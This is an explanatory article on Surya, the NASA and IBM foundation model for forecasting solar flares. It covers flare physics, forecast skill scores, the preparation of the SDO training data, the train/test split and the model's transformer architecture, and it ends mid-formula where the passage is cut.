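# Surya, the NASA and IBM AI model for forecasting solar flares

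## Solar flares, flare forecasting and the origins of Surya

Surya is an open AI model of the Sun, released on 20 August 2025 by NASA, IBM and a group of universities and research institutes. A team at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville, Alabama, led the work. The name is the Sanskrit word for the Sun. Surya is a foundation model, meaning its developers trained it once on a large body of data and then adapted it to several narrower tasks. They first trained it to predict how the Sun would look an hour later, using nine years of images from the Solar Dynamics Observatory (SDO), a NASA satellite launched in 2010. In *Surya*, Roy, Schmude and colleagues (2025) then adapted the model to forecast strong solar flares and the speed of the solar wind (the stream of charged particles from the Sun), estimate the Sun's ultraviolet output, and outline magnetically active areas on its surface.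 Anyone can download the model from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models.

### Flares, active regions and coronal mass ejections

A solar flare is a sudden release of magnetic energy on the Sun, visible as a burst of radiation that lasts minutes to hours. Most large flares start in active regions, areas of strong, complex magnetic field that usually contain groups of sunspots. New magnetic field rises through the surface there, existing field twists and shears, and energy builds up until the field becomes unstable.

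Some of this build-up is visible. In May 2024 two active regions, numbered 13664 and 13668, produced a run of eruptions that drove the strongest geomagnetic storm of the current solar cycle. *The Solar Dynamics Observatory in the Living With a Star Era* (Guhathakurta, 2026) reports that, in the days before the first major flare, new magnetic field surfaced at one of the fastest rates SDO has recorded. Guhathakurta is NASA's programme scientist for SDO and a co-author of the Surya paper. Signs like these show that a region is dangerous, but not the hour at which it will flare.

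The radiation from a flare travels at the speed of light and reaches Earth in a little over eight minutes. Nothing can arrive sooner to give warning, so any useful forecast has to be based on the state of the Sun before the flare. The NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center's reference page *Solar Flares (Radio Blackouts)* describes the main effect. X-rays and extreme ultraviolet light ionise the lower layers of the ionosphere, the electrically charged part of the upper atmosphere, on the side of Earth that faces the Sun. High-frequency radio signals normally travel long distances by bending back from the higher layers, but during a flare they lose their energy in collisions lower down. This causes a radio blackout, mainly between 3 and 30 megahertz, which begins at the same moment as observers see the flare. The radiation also makes GPS less accurate, and it heats and expands the upper atmosphere,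 which increases the drag on satellites in low orbit.

A coronal mass ejection (CME) is a cloud of magnetised plasma, or electrically charged gas, that the Sun throws off and that can weigh billions of tons. The NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center's *Coronal Mass Ejections* gives speeds from below 250 to nearly 3,000 kilometres per second, so the fastest CMEs reach Earth in 15 to 18 hours and slow ones take several days. A CME that reaches Earth can cause a geomagnetic storm, a disturbance of the planet's magnetic field that drives electric currents through power lines and can overload transformers. In 1989 a series of CMEs left the Canadian province of Québec without power for nine hours. The storm of May 2024 caused no serious outages in the United States or Canada, where power companies had prepared better, according to Engadget's *IBM and NASA made an open-source AI model for predicting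 solar weather*.

Flares and CMEs are different events, though they often occur together and news reports tend to treat them as one thing. According to the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center, CMEs that erupt from active regions often accompany large flares, while those from quiet parts of the Sun sometimes occur without a flare. A CME may also miss Earth.

Flares and CMEs also accelerate energetic particles, which threaten astronauts and add to the radiation on high-latitude flights. Guhathakurta writes that a large eruption can multiply the number of these particles many times over, sometimes within minutes and sometimes over a few hours, and that they can arrive before the geomagnetic storm. Astronauts beyond low orbit lack the protection of Earth's magnetic field, so they have the most to gain from a warning before the eruption.

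Forecasters grade flares by letter according to the peak X-ray flux that NOAA's GOES satellites measure at wavelengths of 0.1 to 0.8 nanometres. Each letter stands for ten times the flux of the one before it. The number after the letter is a multiple of that letter's base flux, so an M5 flare peaks at 5 × 10⁻⁵ watts per square metre.

| Flare class | Peak X-ray flux at Earth (watts per square metre) | Radio blackout on NOAA's scale |
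|---|---|---|
| A | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | none |
| B | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | none |
| C | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | none |
| M | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | R1 (minor) from M1, R2 (moderate) from M5 |
| X | 10⁻⁴ and above | R3 (strong) from X1, R4 (severe) from X10, R5 (extreme) from X20 |

In the work on Surya, a strong flare means one of class M or X. This threshold groups an M1 flare with an X10, which is a hundred times brighter in X-rays at its peak, and counts a C9 as no flare. The class is also based only on peak X-ray brightness. Using SDO's third instrument, which measures the Sun's total ultraviolet output, researchers found that some C-class flares have a long, gradual ultraviolet phase that delivers substantial energy to the upper atmosphere and can't be detected from X-ray measurements alone.

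### Three different forecasts

Announcements about Surya refer to predicting solar storms, which covers three separate tasks. Evidence that a model can do one of them is only weak evidence that it can do the others.

Surya's flare forecast is a yes-or-no prediction of whether at least one M- or X-class flare will occur on the visible Sun in the next 24 hours. It does not specify the active region, the hour or the exact class. Roy and colleagues fine-tuned Surya for this task, training it further on labelled examples. Of all Surya's tasks, this one is closest to what official forecasters already publish, because NOAA's three-day forecast includes probabilities for C-, M- and X-class flares.

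An image forecast is a set of pictures predicting how the Sun will look one or two hours later. The pictures don't label flares, so someone has to notice the bright patch, or add up the brightness of all the pixels and see it jump. Roy and colleagues did both, and they call the result "visual" prediction, in contrast to the conventional yes-or-no kind. An image forecast can also start from pictures in which the flare has already begun. When NASA (2025) announced the model, it wrote that early results suggested Surya could predict a flare's structure and evolution "by looking at its beginning phase". That would be useful, but it is different from warning of a flare while the region is still quiet.

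A storm forecast predicts whether a disturbance will reach Earth, when it will arrive and how strong it will be. The forecaster has to follow the plasma across 150 million kilometres of space and estimate the direction of its magnetic field on arrival. NOAA's main physics-based tool for the solar wind, WSA-Enlil, uses SDO's magnetic maps to calculate conditions in the Sun's outer atmosphere and from there outward through space. The Surya paper contains no such forecast. The closest it comes is predicting a single number, the solar wind speed four days ahead. In the talk *Surya FM a foundation model in heliophysics*, project scientist Muñoz-Jaramillo lists a forecast of a geomagnetic index among the planned applications, but not among those with results. Guhathakurta also treats predicting conditions at Earth from the Sun's state as unfinished work that needs better models of transport through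 space.

The announcements do not clearly separate Surya's two-hour pictures from its 24-hour flare forecasts. NASA's release text mentions the two-hour pictures and a 16% improvement over existing benchmarks in neighbouring sentences. Two weeks later, Leese (2025) combined the two on NASA's science data site, writing that Surya can predict flares two hours ahead with an accuracy 16% above the benchmark. In a longer account of the project, NASA (2025) reports the 16% improvement for the 24-hour yes-or-no task. For the two-hour pictures, Roy and colleagues show a few individual flares and give no figure for how accurately the pictures predict flares.

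The longer account also mistakenly presents an image forecast for the early hours of 15 March 2015 as having reproduced the geomagnetic storm of 17 March. The images show a patch of the Sun getting brighter in ultraviolet light. The news site SiliconANGLE went further in *IBM's and NASA's Surya AI model is designed to predict the next* (2025), whose headline mentions a "Carrington-class" storm, a reference to the great geomagnetic storm of 1859.

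### How to score a yes-or-no forecast

A yes-or-no forecast can turn out in four ways. A hit, or true positive (TP), is a "yes" followed by a strong flare. A miss, or false negative (FN), is a "no" followed by a strong flare. A false alarm, or false positive (FP), is a "yes" followed by no strong flare, and a correct negative, or true negative (TN), is a "no" followed by no strong flare. Every score in common use reduces the counts of these four outcomes to one number.

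Accuracy, the share of all forecasts that were right, is a poor measure of flare forecasting because strong flares are rare. *Advances and Challenges in Solar Flare Prediction* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a public data set of 950,047 magnetic images of active regions. Within 24 hours, an M-class flare followed 2.8% of the images and an X-class flare followed 0.3%. A program that always answered "no strong flare" would be right on about 97% of the images but would miss every strong flare.

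Researchers therefore use other scores, and Roy and colleagues report three. The True Skill Statistic (TSS) is the share of flaring periods that the forecast caught, minus the share of quiet periods that it wrongly flagged:

TSS = TP / (TP + FN) − FP / (FP + TN)

It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no skill and 1 for a perfect record. The Heidke Skill Score (HSS) measures the improvement over the agreement that chance alone would produce:

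HSS = 2 (TP × TN − FP × FN) / ((TP + FN)(FN + TN) + (TP + FP)(FP + TN))

Here too 0 means no skill and 1 is perfect. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of flares caught and the share of alarms that were right:

F1 = 2 TP / (2 TP + FP + FN)

Correct negatives do not enter into F1 at all, so a forecast earns nothing from the long quiet stretches that inflate accuracy.

The invented numbers below show how the scores behave. Each row covers 1,000 periods of 24 hours.

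| Forecast and conditions | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct negatives | Accuracy | TSS | HSS | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no"; 50 flaring periods | 0 | 50 | 0 | 950 | 95% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Working forecast; 50 flaring periods | 35 | 15 | 95 | 855 | 89% | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Same working forecast; 500 flaring periods | 350 | 150 | 50 | 450 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

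The useless forecast has the highest accuracy of the three. The working forecast catches 70% of flaring periods and wrongly flags 10% of quiet ones, whether flares are rare or common, so its TSS stays at 0.60. Its HSS and F1 change with how common flares are. F1 doubles between the middle and bottom rows because there are more flares to catch, although the forecast is no better.

This is why Shao and colleagues recommend TSS for comparing models that different groups tested on different data. HSS and F1 allow a fair comparison only on the same test data, or on data with the same mix of flaring and quiet periods. But TSS can fail to reflect a high proportion of false alarms, as the middle row also shows. Of the 130 alarms there, 95 were false, so an operator who shut down equipment at every alarm would do so unnecessarily almost three times out of four. F1 is low as a result, but TSS is still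 0.60.

Many flare models produce a probability instead of a yes or no, so someone has to choose the threshold for an alarm. Lowering the threshold turns some misses into hits and some correct negatives into false alarms. A published TSS therefore depends on both the model and the threshold. A claim such as "16% better" means little without the name of the score and the test data.

### From Prithvi to Surya

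Surya grew out of NASA's 5+1 strategy, which calls for one foundation model for each of the agency's five science divisions and one large language model to connect them. Kevin Murphy, NASA's chief science data officer, publicly champions the strategy. NASA and IBM had already been working together since 2023 on the Prithvi family of models, which began with satellite images of the Earth's surface. Via Satellite (2025) reports that they added a model for weather and climate in 2024. The Interagency Implementation and Advanced Concepts Team (IMPACT) at Marshall does NASA's part of this work. Its AI lead, Rahul Ramachandran, counts Surya as the third foundation model the team has delivered.

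The project formally began with a meeting on 2 and 3 October 2024 at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, where participants discussed the architecture, the science and the uses that solar physicists would care about most. That month the engineers published a design paper, *AI Foundation Model for Heliophysics* (Roy, Singh and colleagues, 2024). (Heliophysics is the study of the Sun and its influence on the solar system.) The paper reports training runs on several designs, so some of the engineering probably began before the meeting.

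Surya's first design had 1.8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It followed the method used for the first Prithvi model, in which the network learns to fill in hidden parts of an image. The engineers hid half of each image and also had the network predict an image 12 to 60 minutes ahead. After 30 passes through four years of data, the results were, in their words, "not good at all". They tried hiding between 10% and 80% of the image, but the network still struggled to fill in the missing patches.

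Their next design processed the image as a set of spatial frequencies. Missing patches would spoil that calculation, so they dropped the gap-filling and kept only the prediction of a later image. Surya is based on a hybrid of that design and another technique. In an early trial on a few years of images, the hybrid's predictions for three ultraviolet wavelengths scored between 0.83 and 0.90 on a measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical. Most of the others scored between 0.4 and 0.65. The version that NASA and IBM released ten months later has 366 million parameters, about a fifth as many as the failed first attempt.

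The work was divided roughly as follows:

- IMPACT led the development. Sujit Roy was its lead engineer, and Roy's colleagues there prepared the data and did much of the training.
- IBM designed the architecture jointly with IMPACT. Johannes Schmude led its engineers, who worked on training and on making the model run efficiently.
- The University of Alabama in Huntsville played a double part. Roy and most of the other IMPACT engineers hold posts at its Earth System Science Center, while Dinesha Hegde, from its space science department, worked on the solar wind forecast.
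- Southwest Research Institute, a non-profit research organisation, supplied the project scientist, Andrés Muñoz-Jaramillo, who led a science team of twelve from several institutions.

The science team was responsible for correcting and aligning the SDO data, devising the performance measures and validating the results, according to Southwest Research Institute's *SwRI scientist leads science team contributions to a new NASA heliophysics AI* (2025). Researchers at Georgia State University handled the flare forecasts. Members of the project that built Surya therefore designed and ran its first tests, which is normal for a new model but is a reason to look for independent tests. Part of the computing came from a US National Science Foundation programme that gives researchers access to large computers, with support from the chip maker NVIDIA.

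Muñoz-Jaramillo, the project scientist, describes Surya's purpose more modestly than the press releases do. He calls it "an experiment" to find out whether it is worthwhile for NASA to train a big, expensive model once so that scientists who could never afford to train one can reuse it. On that view, the flare forecast is one of several demonstrations, and the larger question is whether other researchers adopt the model.

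### Earlier foundation models of the Sun

Two foundation models trained on SDO images appeared in the autumn of 2024, before IBM Research introduced Surya as "a first-of-its-kind foundation model for solar physics". Much of the press repeated IBM's phrase, which is wrong as it stands.

The earlier model, SDO-FM, came out on 3 October 2024, the second day of the Huntsville meeting, and NASA funded it too. Walsh, Gass and colleagues, who worked at several universities and the company Trillium Technologies, described it in *A Foundation Model for the Solar Dynamics Observatory* (2024). One of them, Anne Spalding of Trillium, also co-authored the Surya paper. They reduced SDO's images to 512 by 512 pixels and trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short string of numbers and then rebuild it. The compressed data take up about 0.2% of the original space.

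SDO-FM does not forecast the Sun. Walsh and colleagues tested it on four jobs that older methods could already do:

- estimating a standard radio measure of solar activity
- standing in for a broken ultraviolet sensor on SDO
- rebuilding missing images
- correcting for the gradual dimming of SDO's ultraviolet camera

SDO-FM matched or beat the older methods on all four tasks, and needed a fraction of the training time on all but the last. The team said this version "can only emulate proven scientific results". *CORONA-Fields* (2025) describes a solar wind classifier that another team built on SDO-FM because the model was already trained. SDOFMv2's *SDO Foundation Models for Heliophysics (v2)* documents a second version of the model.

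The other predecessor, Solaris, is more similar to Surya. Abdul Majid, Sittoni and Tudisco (2024) trained a network of about 110 million parameters to take two sets of ultraviolet images, twelve hours apart, and predict the images twelve hours after the second set. Their data covered thirteen years, again at 512 by 512 pixels. They then retrained the model for a wavelength that was not in its original training data. After 25 training steps, it did better than an identical network trained from scratch for 775 steps. They called Solaris the first foundation model for forecasting the Sun's atmosphere, and the dates support this claim, since SDO-FM rebuilt images and did not predict later ones.

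The technical paper makes only a narrower claim for Surya. Roy and colleagues cite both earlier models, point out that both used 512 by 512 pixels, and describe Surya as the first to train at SDO's full resolution of 4,096 by 4,096. IBM's press release has a similar qualifier, describing the first such model "trained on high resolution solar observation data" (IBM, 2025), and with that qualifier the claim holds. A full-resolution image has 64 times as many pixels, so an active region that fills a few dozen pixels at the lower resolution fills a few thousand at the higher one.

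Surya's claim to be first does not depend on whether the extra detail improves forecasts, and the developers' flare test does not show whether it does. They compared Surya with AlexNet and ResNet50, two older general-purpose image-recognition networks, and not with SDO-FM or Solaris.

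## The solar images Surya was trained on

Surya's training data come from two of SDO's three instruments. The Atmospheric Imaging Assembly (AIA) photographs the Sun's atmosphere in ultraviolet light, and the Helioseismic and Magnetic Imager (HMI) maps the magnetic field and the motion of gas at the surface. One observation is a stack of 13 matched images of the whole visible disk, eight from AIA and five from HMI, each 4,096 by 4,096 pixels. Each stack contains about 218 million pixel values, and the archive has one stack for every 12 minutes.

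### What the 13 channels show

AIA's eight channels differ in wavelength, measured in ångströms (Å), or tenths of a nanometre. Most of the filters pass a narrow band of light from one or two ions, which are atoms that have lost electrons. Each ion exists only within a certain temperature range, so AIA's images separate the gas by temperature. The layers of the Sun's atmosphere, from the bottom up, are the photosphere (the visible surface), the chromosphere, the thin transition region where the temperature climbs steeply, and the corona. The temperatures below are rounded from NASA's list of SDO's channels.

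| Channel | What it shows | Typical temperature (kelvin) |
|---|---|---|
| AIA 1600 Å | upper photosphere, transition region | 100,000 |
| AIA 304 Å | chromosphere, transition region | 50,000 |
| AIA 171 Å | quiet corona | 600,000 |
| AIA 193 Å | corona, and hot flare plasma | 1.3 million and 20 million |
| AIA 211 Å | corona above active regions | 2 million |
| AIA 335 Å | corona above active regions | 2.5 million |
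| AIA 94 Å | flaring regions | 6 million |
| AIA 131 Å | flaring regions | 10 to 16 million |
| HMI, four magnetic maps | magnetic field at the photosphere | 5,000 |
| HMI, one velocity map | gas moving towards or away from SDO | 5,000 |

According to NASA's *SDO Wavelength Graphics*, the 171 Å images also show coronal loops, giant arcs of gas that trace the magnetic field, and the 131 Å images show the hottest material in a flare. Flares therefore stand out best at 94 and 131 Å, the wavelengths in which the developers usually display Surya's flare predictions.

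HMI observes a single spectral line of iron in visible light, at 6173 Å. Magnetic fields split and polarise this line, and moving gas shifts it. The four magnetic maps all describe the Sun's surface. One gives the part of the field along the line of sight, and the other three give the full field as three components. No channel measures the magnetic field in the corona, where flares release their energy, and SDO never observes the far side of the Sun.

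The 12-minute interval also comes from HMI. The instrument takes a full set of frames for the vector field every 135 seconds, but its processing software combines them every 12 minutes to reduce noise, as Hoeksema, Liu and colleagues (2014) explain in *The Helioseismic and Magnetic Imager (HMI) Vector Magnetic Field Pipeline*. AIA photographs the Sun every 12 seconds in each extreme ultraviolet channel, so Surya's archive keeps about one in 60 of those images. A flare that lasts a few minutes can start and end between two archived images.

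### Preparing the images

Surya was trained on solar images that its developers had heavily corrected but nobody had labelled. NASA's announcement said that Surya "learns directly from raw solar data", which is true in the sense that the data were unlabelled. *SuryaBench* (Roy, Hegde and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the data and describes the dataset and test tasks released with the model. The image archive is the core of SuryaBench, and the rest consists of labels for flares, solar wind and other tasks.

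The corrections matter because a network that learns to predict the next image will pick up any regular change in its data, including changes in the telescope. The developers took six steps:

1. They turned every image so that solar north points up, and moved the centre of the Sun to the centre of the image. SDO's roll and pointing vary, and an HMI image can be upside down relative to its AIA partner. Without this step, a turn of the spacecraft would look like a sudden movement of every active region.
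2. They put all images on one scale of 0.6 arcseconds per pixel, about 435 kilometres at the centre of the Sun's disk. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) HMI's own pixels cover 0.5 arcseconds, so a sunspot would be 20% wider in its maps than in AIA's images, and the magnetic field would line up with the wrong patch of ultraviolet light.
3. They corrected for AIA's exposure times, which range from 0.05 to 2.9 seconds. Otherwise a longer exposure would look like a brighter Sun.
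4. They multiplied the AIA images by correction factors for the ageing of the sensors, which the instrument's science team publishes. Uncorrected images show a Sun that seems to fade over the years.
5. They gave the solar disk a fixed radius of 976 arcseconds. Earth's orbit is slightly elliptical and SDO travels with Earth, so the Sun would otherwise appear to shrink by about 3% between January and July and then grow again.
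6. They matched each HMI observation with AIA images from the same moment. If any of those had a quality warning, they looked for a good set within two minutes, and if there was none they left the observation out. This prevents ultraviolet light from one moment being paired with a magnetic field from another. It also keeps out blurred or badly pointed images, which a network could mistake for a change on the Sun.

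The correction for ageing has the largest long-term effect. Solar activity rises and falls over about 11 years, and Solar Cycle 25, which began in December 2019, has been more active than Cycle 24. In the SuryaBench paper, Roy and colleagues plot average brightness before and after the correction, and only the corrected data properly show the stronger activity of Cycle 25. Without the correction, a model trained on Cycle 24 would receive images of Cycle 25 that were too dim.

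The correction multiplies pixel values, which can push some above 16,383, the highest value AIA can record. The developers reduced those pixels to that limit, so differences in brightness above it are lost. Resampling HMI's maps also loses some detail, because each new pixel is a weighted average of the four nearest original ones.

One yearly pattern remains in the images even after they are rotated to put solar north at the top. Earth's orbit is tilted relative to the Sun's equator, so SDO observes the Sun from slightly north of the equator for half the year and slightly south of it for the other half.

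### Compressing the range of values

Most pixels show quiet Sun, and a few show flares or sunspots with values hundreds of times larger. Modellers often take logarithms of such data so that the few extreme pixels don't swamp the rest. Roy and colleagues used a modified logarithm on every channel:

y = sign(x) × log(1 + |x| / 100)

Here x is the measured value, log is the natural logarithm, and sign(x) keeps the direction of magnetic fields and velocities, which can be negative. The developers then subtracted each channel's average and divided by its standard deviation, so that all 13 channels have a similar spread.

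The division by 100 reduces the effect of noise in the magnetic maps. Roy and colleagues put the noise in HMI's line-of-sight map at 15 gauss (a unit of magnetic field strength), while the strongest fields HMI records are about 4,500 gauss. A plain logarithm stretches small values the most, and here those are mostly noise. It gives log(16) = 2.77 at 15 gauss and log(4,501) = 8.41 at 4,500 gauss, so noise takes up 33% of the scale. With the division, the same fields give log(1.15) = 0.14 and log(46) = 3.83, and noise takes up only 4%.

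| Field strength (gauss) | Plain logarithm | Share of scale below this field | With division by 100 | Share of scale below this field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.77 | 33% | 0.14 | 4% |
| 100 | 4.62 | 55% | 0.69 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 82% | 2.40 | 63% |
| 4,500 | 8.41 | 100% | 3.83 | 100% |

Fields above 1,000 gauss, such as those in sunspots, gain the most. Their share of the scale doubles from 18% to 37%.

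The 15-gauss figure applies to only one of the four magnetic maps. In *ARENA*, Bauer, Asensio Ramos and colleagues (2026) built a flare forecaster from the same image archive. They put the noise at about 7 gauss for the line-of-sight map but 70 gauss for the three vector maps. At 70 gauss, Surya's formula gives 0.53, or 14% of the scale, so noise remains a larger problem in the vector maps than the developers' example suggests.

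Bauer and colleagues rejected logarithms for magnetic data. They capped all fields at 300 gauss and scaled the weaker ones evenly, which makes a 500-gauss field indistinguishable from a 3,000-gauss one. That may be acceptable for a yes-or-no flare forecast, but Surya has to predict the magnetic maps themselves, so its developers had good reason to preserve the differences between strong fields.

### The size of the archive

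The archive runs from 13 May 2010 to 31 December 2024. The Surya paper, by Roy and colleagues, gives its size as around 257 terabytes, but the SuryaBench paper and the dataset's page (*ML-Ready Multi-Modal Image Dataset from SDO*, by Roy, Hegde and colleagues) both give about 360. The larger figure fits the whole archive better, because the Surya paper reports about 605,000 available observations, which would take up 363 terabytes at roughly 600 megabytes each. The years 2011 to 2019 alone would take up about 250 terabytes, so the smaller figure may refer only to the years used for pretraining.

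*A Machine Learning Dataset Prepared From the NASA Solar Dynamics Observatory Mission* (Galvez et al., 2019) describes an earlier public collection of SDO images, which were 512 by 512 pixels. SuryaBench's images are full-size, and anyone can download them, though few research groups could store them all.

### Training days and test days

For pretraining, the developers used only the years 2011 to 2019 and divided each year by date in the same way:

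| Day of the year | Dates | Use | Total days over nine years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 14 | 1 to 14 January | buffer, unused | 126 |
| 15 to 31 | 15 to 31 January | testing | 153 |
| 32 to 45 | 1 to 14 February | buffer, unused | 126 |
| 46 onwards | 15 February to 31 December | training | 2,882 |

Picking test examples at random, as machine-learning researchers often do, doesn't work for solar images. The Sun changes little in 12 minutes, so a random test image would usually have nearly identical training images on either side. Choosing whole days at random helps only a little, because an active region can stay in view for almost two weeks. Either method causes data leakage, in which information from the test period reaches the model during training and inflates its scores. Galvez and colleagues point out that a random split never tests a model on large structures it hasn't seen.

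Ahmadzadeh, Aydin and colleagues (2021), in *How to Train Your Flare Prediction Model*, measured the effect on flare forecasts. A support vector machine, an older and simpler kind of classifier, reached an average TSS of 0.60 when they trained it on one period and tested it on another. It scored higher when they drew the training and test examples at random from the same period, even though no example was in both sets. They note that researchers sometimes take such results as proof that a model is robust.

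Holding out whole years avoids this problem, but activity varies so much over the solar cycle that one year may have many flares and another almost none. *Reconstructing Synthetic SDO/AIA 193 Å EUV Images from He I 10830 Å* (Marena, Li and colleagues, 2026) used five years of images and held out November and December of every year. Another option is to keep all images of one active region on the same side of the split. This still leaks some information, because regions on the disk at the same time can set off each other's flares, as Sun, Bobra and colleagues (2022) explain in *Predicting Solar Flares Using CNN and LSTM on Two Solar Cycles*.

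Surya's data split resembles the one Marena and colleagues chose, with buffers added. The SuryaBench paper recommends a gap of at least half a solar rotation between training and test data, so that the regions that faced Earth have mostly moved to the far side. The Sun takes about 27 days to rotate as seen from Earth, so 14 days is just enough.

But some regions last long enough to rotate back into view. A region in the middle of the disk on 20 January returns there on about 16 February, which is a training day. Nearly every test day has a training day 27 days before or after it. So although the buffers keep nearly identical images from appearing in both training and testing, the same region can still appear in both at different ages. This probably matters little for predicting an image one hour ahead, since the region will have changed a good deal in a month.

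### What a January test can show

The test days all fall in the second half of January in each year from 2011 to 2019, so they cover most of Cycle 24's rise, its peak in 2014 and its decline. Flares have no preferred season, so January is as suitable as any other month. However, the test set contains few separate samples, because its 153 days form nine blocks of 17 days, and neighbouring days within a block show mostly the same active regions. The number of strong flares in the test set therefore depends on solar activity during only nine half-months. The two January flares that the developers present as predictions outside the training data both fell on buffer days.

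The viewing angle is also nearly the same throughout the test. Earth is south of the Sun's equator in January, so the test doesn't measure how well Surya handles images taken from north of the equator, although it was trained on many of them.

The developers left out the years from 2020 onwards so that they and others could later test Surya on images it had never seen. This matters most for the tasks that came after pretraining. A flare forecast for June 2014, for example, isn't a fair test even if that month was absent from the flare training data, because Surya has already learned from that month's images, including those taken in the hours after the forecast. A forecast for May 2024 doesn't have this problem.

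SuryaBench has a different default split, which uses 2010 to 2018 for training, 2019 for validation (choosing settings during development) and 2020 for testing. Both 2019 and 2020 were close to the minimum of the solar cycle and had few strong flares, which is hard to reconcile with the SuryaBench paper's advice to sample the whole cycle. Surya's pretraining also included most of 2019, so only the 2020 data is new to the model.

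### Fourteen years or nine

NASA originally announced that Surya was trained on 14 years of data. It corrected this to nine in an editor's note dated 20 August 2025, the day of the release, and in its longer account (NASA, 2025). The archive covers more than 14 years, but the developers used only nine of them for pretraining, and those nine include the test and buffer days. The 2,882 training days add up to 7.9 years. In July 2026, NASA and IBM's Hugging Face page still described Surya as trained on 14 years of observations.

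## How the model works and how it was trained

Surya is a neural network that takes two observations of the Sun, made an hour apart, and predicts how the Sun will look an hour after the second. Each observation is one 13-channel stack from the archive, so an input contains 2 × 13 × 4,096 × 4,096 values, or about 436 million. At 32 bits per value, an input takes up 1.7 gigabytes, more than the network's 366 million parameters, which take up about 1.5 gigabytes.

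Much of Surya's design follows from the high resolution of the images from NASA's Solar Dynamics Observatory (SDO). In NASA's account of the project, Sujit Roy, who co-led the work for NASA's IMPACT team, says that SDO's "extreme resolution demanded careful design under high memory constraints". One layer compresses the input, which then passes through two spectral gating blocks and eight long-short attention blocks before a decoder turns the result back into images.

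### From pixels to tokens

Surya is a transformer, the type of network behind most large language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are lists of numbers that each represent one piece of the input. A token usually represents a word or part of a word in a language model, but in Surya it represents a patch of 16 by 16 pixels in an image of the Sun. The image is 256 patches wide and 256 high, which gives 65,536 tokens. At the centre of the Sun's disk, each patch is about 7,000 kilometres across, a little more than half the diameter of Earth.

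A patch has 256 pixels in each of 13 channels at two times, or 6,656 numbers in all. A linear layer compresses them into a token of 1,280 numbers, each a weighted sum of all 6,656. The network learns the weights during training and uses the same ones for every patch.

This first layer mixes all the channels and both times into a single 256 by 256 grid of tokens, so later layers don't receive separate ultraviolet and magnetic images, or separate earlier and later ones. Because attention by itself ignores the order of the tokens, Surya uses a Fourier position embedding, which encodes each patch's location as a set of wave values.

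The network needs information from other patches to predict each patch, even when the Sun is quiet. The Sun's 27-day rotation moves a feature in the middle of the disk by about 6,700 kilometres in an hour, almost exactly the width of one patch, so most of what will appear in a patch an hour from now is currently in the patch next to it. The ten blocks in the middle of the network move information between patches.

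### The spectral gating blocks

The first two blocks use the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Long waves describe broad shapes and short ones describe edges and fine texture. Surya applies the transform to its tokens and not to the original pixels. If one takes the first of the 1,280 numbers from every token, they form a 256 by 256 map, and so do the second numbers, the third and so on. Each block processes all 1,280 maps as follows:

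1. The Fourier transform turns the map into 256 × 129 frequencies. The second number is 129 because the other frequencies mirror these and would add no information.
2. The block multiplies each frequency by its own learned weight. The weight is a complex number, so it can strengthen or weaken a wave and also shift it sideways.
3. The inverse Fourier transform turns the result back into a map.

In symbols, with X for the tokens, F for the Fourier transform, W for the learned weights and ⊙ for multiplication frequency by frequency:

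X′ = F⁻¹(W ⊙ F(X))

A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately, and the block adds the outcome to its original input.

Multiplying frequencies in this way has the same effect as sliding a filter as large as the whole image across the map, so even the first block can carry information from any patch to any other. The drawback is that the filter is fixed once training ends, so it treats active regions the same as quiet Sun and the edge of the disk the same as the middle.

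Surya places spectral layers before attention layers, an idea that comes from image recognition. Patro, Namboodiri and Agneeswaran (2023) argued in *SpectFormer* that attention layers alone capture local features poorly and that spectral layers alone handle the overall content of an image poorly. They tested 12-layer networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. With attention layers only, the network named the right object in 79.8% of the photographs, and with spectral layers only, in 78.6%. Four spectral layers followed by eight attention layers reached 80.2%, a gain of only 0.4 percentage points over attention alone. Putting the spectral layers last reduced accuracy to 79.0%, which is worse than using attention alone.

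In the networks Patro and colleagues tested, each spectral layer had fewer parameters than the attention layer it replaced, so the all-spectral network was the smallest, with 16 million parameters against 22 million. Surya's spectral layers are much larger because they need a weight for every frequency, and the number of frequencies grows with the number of patches. Surya's images have 65,536 patches each, compared with 196 in the photographs used in those tests. Each of Surya's two spectral weight matrices contains 256 × 129 × 1,280 complex numbers, or 84,541,440 parameters when the real and imaginary parts are counted separately. Together, the two matrices hold about 169 million parameters, or 46% of the model.

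These matrices also limit Surya to one image size. A 512 by 512 image would produce a 32 by 32 grid of tokens, which the weights don't fit. A user with smaller images has to enlarge them or adapt the filters.

### The long-short attention blocks

Attention lets the network decide from the content of an image which patches should influence each other. Each token produces three strings of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The network compares a token's query with the keys of other tokens and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. It then takes the average of the values using those weights. The standard formula is:

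Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns scores into weights.

Full attention compares every token with every token and calculates a score for each comparison. For Surya, this would require 65,536 × 65,536 scores, or about 4.3 billion. At 16 bits each, they would take up 8.6 gigabytes for one attention head, and transformers usually run several heads in each block. Ten heads would need 86 gigabytes for a single block, which is more than the 80 gigabytes on the larger version of NVIDIA's A100, the processor Surya's developers used. Programmers can avoid storing all the scores at once by calculating them in pieces, but the computer still has to calculate every one.

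High resolution causes the problem. With patches of the same size, the 512 by 512 images of the earlier solar models would give 1,024 tokens and about a million scores, which any modern graphics processor (GPU) can handle. Surya's images give 64 times as many tokens and would need 4,096 times as many scores.

Surya uses an attention method that was introduced in *Long-Short Transformer* (Zhu, Ping and colleagues, 2021) for long documents and high-resolution images. The method replaces full attention with two kinds that need less computation.

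Short-range attention divides the grid into small square windows. Each token compares itself with every token in its own window, exactly as in full attention, and with none outside it. If Ω stands for one window:

softmax(Q_Ω K_Ωᵀ / √d + b) V_Ω

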